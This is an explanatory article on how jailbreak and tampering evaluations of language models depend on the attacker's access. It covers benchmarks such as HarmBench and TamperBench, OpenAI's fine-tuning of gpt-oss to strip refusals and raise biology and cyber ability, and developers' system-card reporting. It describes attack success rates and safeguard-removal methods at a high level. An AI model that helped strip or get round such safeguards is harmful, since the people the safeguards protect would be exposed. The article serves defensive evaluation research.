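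In their own experiments, they ran 16 attacks that need only an interface and four that need internal information, using 11 models and nine defences. They tested 1,662 configurations, including runs without an attack or a defence but excluding combinations that the available access didn't allow. All 20 attacks end in a prompt, and the experiments didn't cover extended conversations or lasting changes to the model. All nine defences are added around the model without retraining it, and none was tested against an attacker who could run the model without the defence.

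Giving the attacker more information does not necessarily make an evaluation a harder test. On Qwen3-8B, the best of the 16 interface attacks succeeded on 97% of requests, while the best of the four white-box attacks succeeded on 78%. An attacker with the weights can also run the interface attacks, so the 78% figure understates what that attacker can do.

The access a defence requires can depend on its implementation, so two papers that report results for a "perplexity filter" may assume different access. These filters usually screen the user's prompt and need no access to the target. Hong and colleagues instead tested a version that scores the target's answers using the target's own token probabilities, and they list it as requiring white-box access.

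An attack's success also depends on the attacker's other resources. One of the attacks uses a helper model to write its prompts. When Hong and colleagues changed only the helper, the success rate on Qwen3-8B ranged from 27% to 61%. An attacker who could try all four helpers would have succeeded on 88% of requests. The access level was the same throughout, so a fair comparison needs to state these other resources as well as the access level.

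### What a standard score leaves out

HarmBench and JailbreakBench, two of the most widely used jailbreak benchmarks, test how a model responds to harmful inputs. According to Hong and colleagues' comparison of earlier work, HarmBench covers 18 attacks, 32 models and one defence, and JailbreakBench covers four attacks, four models and five defences. The table compares them with the experiments in the two surveys and with two evaluations that include tampering.

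| Evaluation | Attacks on the input | Attacks on embeddings or activations | Attacks on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| JailbreakBench | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Hong and colleagues | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Xu and colleagues | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Che and colleagues | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| TamperBench | 0 | 1 | 8 |

A defence can thus earn a standard score in any of the first four rows without facing an attack on the model's internals. Every model failed TamperBench, but even a defence that did well there could fail against an ordinary rewritten prompt, which TamperBench does not test. Only Che and colleagues' study covers all three columns, and they designed it to compare kinds of attack, not as a standard test for new defences.

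Researchers often use only part of a benchmark, so readers can't tell from its name which attacks were run. Hong and colleagues took harmful requests from HarmBench, JailbreakBench and a third collection, and used HarmBench's classifier as one of their three judges, but chose the attacks themselves. Li and colleagues gave HarmBench requests to human testers, and the MixAT team used 40 HarmBench requests with seven tests of its own choosing. Readers may therefore learn from a "HarmBench success rate" where the requests came from, but not what the attacker could do.

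Two surveys of benchmarks have no column for the attacker's access in their comparisons of earlier work. Hong and colleagues compare 26 surveys, toolkits and benchmarks by their numbers of models, attacks, defences and judges, and by whether the researchers kept settings constant. Xu and colleagues compare 28 works on measures such as stability, cost and loss of usefulness, and criticise 20 of them for judging attacks by success rate alone.

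### Comparing defences when attacks have no limit

Adding columns would help readers see what a test covers, but Rando and colleagues argue that there is a more fundamental problem. Researchers working on image classifiers usually agreed on a limit for attacks, such as changing each pixel by at most 8 out of 255 brightness levels. Withstanding such small changes was a minimum requirement and never enough to make a classifier secure in practice, but the shared limit let researchers compare two defences by a single number.

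Jailbreak research has no agreed limit on which prompts an attacker may use. Any prompt might draw out a harmful answer, so researchers usually allow all of them, and one team's attacks may have little in common with another's. It also isn't clear which prompts should count as attacks. If a user asks a model to repeat a harmful passage the user supplied, the output is harmful but reveals no meaningful weakness.

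Attackers who can change the weights make the comparison even harder. Rando and colleagues note that the gradients for a model's weights often have about a thousand times as many dimensions as those for its input, and that the evaluator has many more settings to choose. An attack may therefore fail because the evaluator chose poor settings. Success is also hard to define, because nobody can prevent someone who has a copy of the model from editing it. The evaluator has to establish whether the edits taught the model anything new and whether it remained useful.

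Rando and colleagues discuss several replies in their appendix. One is that the field deliberately took on harder problems by studying attacks that people actually carry out instead of an artificial exercise. Researchers could have limited jailbreaks to a fixed-length prefix or a few changes per sentence, but mostly chose not to. Rando and colleagues accept that demonstrations against real systems are valuable when the danger is clear, but they recommend narrower, formally defined problems for scientific progress. They want each paper to state which of the two purposes it serves.

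Another reply is that newer models are clearly harder to attack, so progress must be measurable. They agree that this may be true on average but see little improvement in the worst case. A third reply is that combining several imperfect safeguards may make failures rare enough. They grant that such combinations protect users but object that complicated, secret systems are hard for outsiders to analyse.

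Limits on attackers' effort can restore some comparability. TamperBench gave each fine-tuning attack 40 trials per model, and FAR.AI estimated the dollar cost of a reliable jailbreak. Readers can meaningfully compare two defences tested with the same budget and access level. However, a budget is a weaker basis for comparison than a limit on pixel changes, because a better attack increases the damage an attacker can do for $1,000 but leaves the set of permitted pixel changes the same.

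### OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested what an attacker could do by changing the weights. Its researchers wrote that developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated misuse by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe requests. This measurement doesn't cover attackers who download a model and modify it.

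The study assumes an attacker who has technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but who cannot train a comparable model from scratch. It focuses on the larger of the two gpt-oss models. OpenAI first removed the model's refusals using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for producing the outputs the trainer wants. The refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

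OpenAI then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. It compared them with other open-weight models and with o3, one of its strongest hosted models at the time. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which it assumes a significantly higher risk of severe harm under its safety framework.

In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the others. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned version exceeded the estimated expert score of about 20%. A test of refusals alone would not have shown that difference. Experts still did better than the fine-tuned model at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In separate tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3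 on average.

Fine-tuning helped much less in cybersecurity. OpenAI trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles, but its improvement on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error. No model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. The original gpt-oss never refused in these tests, so removing refusals did not help. Most failures came from general problems such as poor time management.

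These results measure capability after the safeguards have failed. Unlike TamperBench's, they don't compare defences or show how much work it takes to remove one. OpenAI's approach may be more useful for a decision about release, because if a model's safeguards are likely to fail, its developer needs to know how much the model could then help an attacker.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of existing open models, and this contributed to its decision to release the weights. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. But the fine-tuning data covered only some of the relevant skills, and the tools OpenAI used were fairly simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model. OpenAI also warned that a series of releases could each add a little capability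 and together reach a dangerous level.

The study also suggests that partial filtering of training data may achieve little. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology-related collections in gpt-oss's training data, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, whose training data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. This does not contradict O'Brien and colleagues, who removed far more of the relevant text.

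### What developers report about hosted models

In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a document describing the model and the company's tests of it, Anthropic reports that the model resists misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 but is slightly more susceptible to prefill and to harmful system prompts. A test limited to the user's messages could have missed both regressions. Like FAR.AI's prefill results for Kimi, this is a reason to report results for each interface feature separately.

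The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 covers single messages and longer conversations, and compares access through claude.ai and the API. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt made the model handle harmful requests better than it did through the API without a system prompt. A customer who builds a product on the API would need the API result, since claude.ai's instructions don't protect that product.

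Some results apply to a model together with its filters. In September 2026, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1, whose classifiers it had deliberately set to block some harmless uses. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards so that it can be open to all users, while organisations with approved purposes can apply for Mythos. A jailbreak test of Fable therefore doesn't measure how the underlying model behaves with looser safeguards, or how a stolen copy would behave with none.

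Developers also use their own access to the internals of hosted models, though often for purposes other than jailbreak testing. Anthropic examined Sonnet 5's internal representations and found that they largely distinguish tests from real use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, lists a white-box section in the Mythos 5.2 system card, but it is in the chapter on alignment rather than the one on safeguards, so "white-box" in a system card can refer to something other than a jailbreak test.

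Developers come closer to testing weight access when they make "helpful-only" versions of their models, which don't refuse, and measure what these can do. OpenAI used such a version of o3 in the gpt-oss study as an upper estimate of what an attacker could achieve through jailbreaks. Anthropic tested one for Opus 5 and found it well below the ability needed to run an online influence campaign on its own. These tests estimate the harm if all refusals failed, but not how likely that is.

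When a system card doesn't mention an access level, the developer may not have tested it or may have kept the result private. The two surveys, by contrast, state what they excluded, so readers know that nobody in those experiments fine-tuned a model. Developers sometimes have good reasons to withhold details. OpenAI described its fine-tuning only in general terms and did not release the resulting weights, because the details and the weights could both help attackers. A developer could still state whether it tested each access level, even if it keeps the method or the result private, so that readers could tell an untested access level from one whose results are confidential.

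### Should hosted models face tests beyond text?

Testing changes to a hosted model's activations or weights may be useful to its developer, even though users can't make such changes. Part of the evidence comes from Che and colleagues' unlearning experiments, in which mild tampering gave some indication of how well text attacks would work.

The other main argument for testing a hosted model's weights is that outsiders may later get more access to the model. Someone could steal or leak the weights, or the company may decide to offer fine-tuning or publish an older model. Testing in advance shows what protection the company would then be relying on.

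The argument against such tests is that they can penalise a defence for attacks its users can't make. An output filter may stop nearly every jailbreak on a hosted service, but it would score zero in a test that begins by removing it. Zou and colleagues made a similar point about the embedding attack on circuit breakers. Tests that assume deeper access can also rank defences wrongly for hosted services, as Che and colleagues' comparison of unlearning methods showed. A developer who optimised for the tampering score might sacrifice usefulness, or even protection against prompt-based attacks, for robustness to attacks that no customer can make.

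How much weight to give a possible theft depends on how likely it is. Suppose attackers get harmful answers to 1% of requests with defence A and 5% with defence B, but a thief who fine-tunes the stolen model gets 95% with A and 60% with B. If $p$ is the probability of theft, the expected rates are

$$A:\ (1-p)\cdot 1\%+p\cdot 95\%\qquad\qquad B:\ (1-p)\cdot 5\%+p\cdot 60\%$$

A has the lower rate as long as $p$ is below about 10%. The calculation is crude, because a hosted service may face thousands of ordinary attackers, while a theft might involve only one group that could be far more dangerous. But it shows that people can accept both sets of test results and still disagree about which defence to use.

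Developers can resolve most of the dispute by not combining the results into one score. For a hosted model, they should use the text-level result, with all filters in place, to judge whether the service is safe enough for its users. Tests of embeddings, activations and weights are better suited to finding hidden weaknesses and deciding how carefully to guard the weights.
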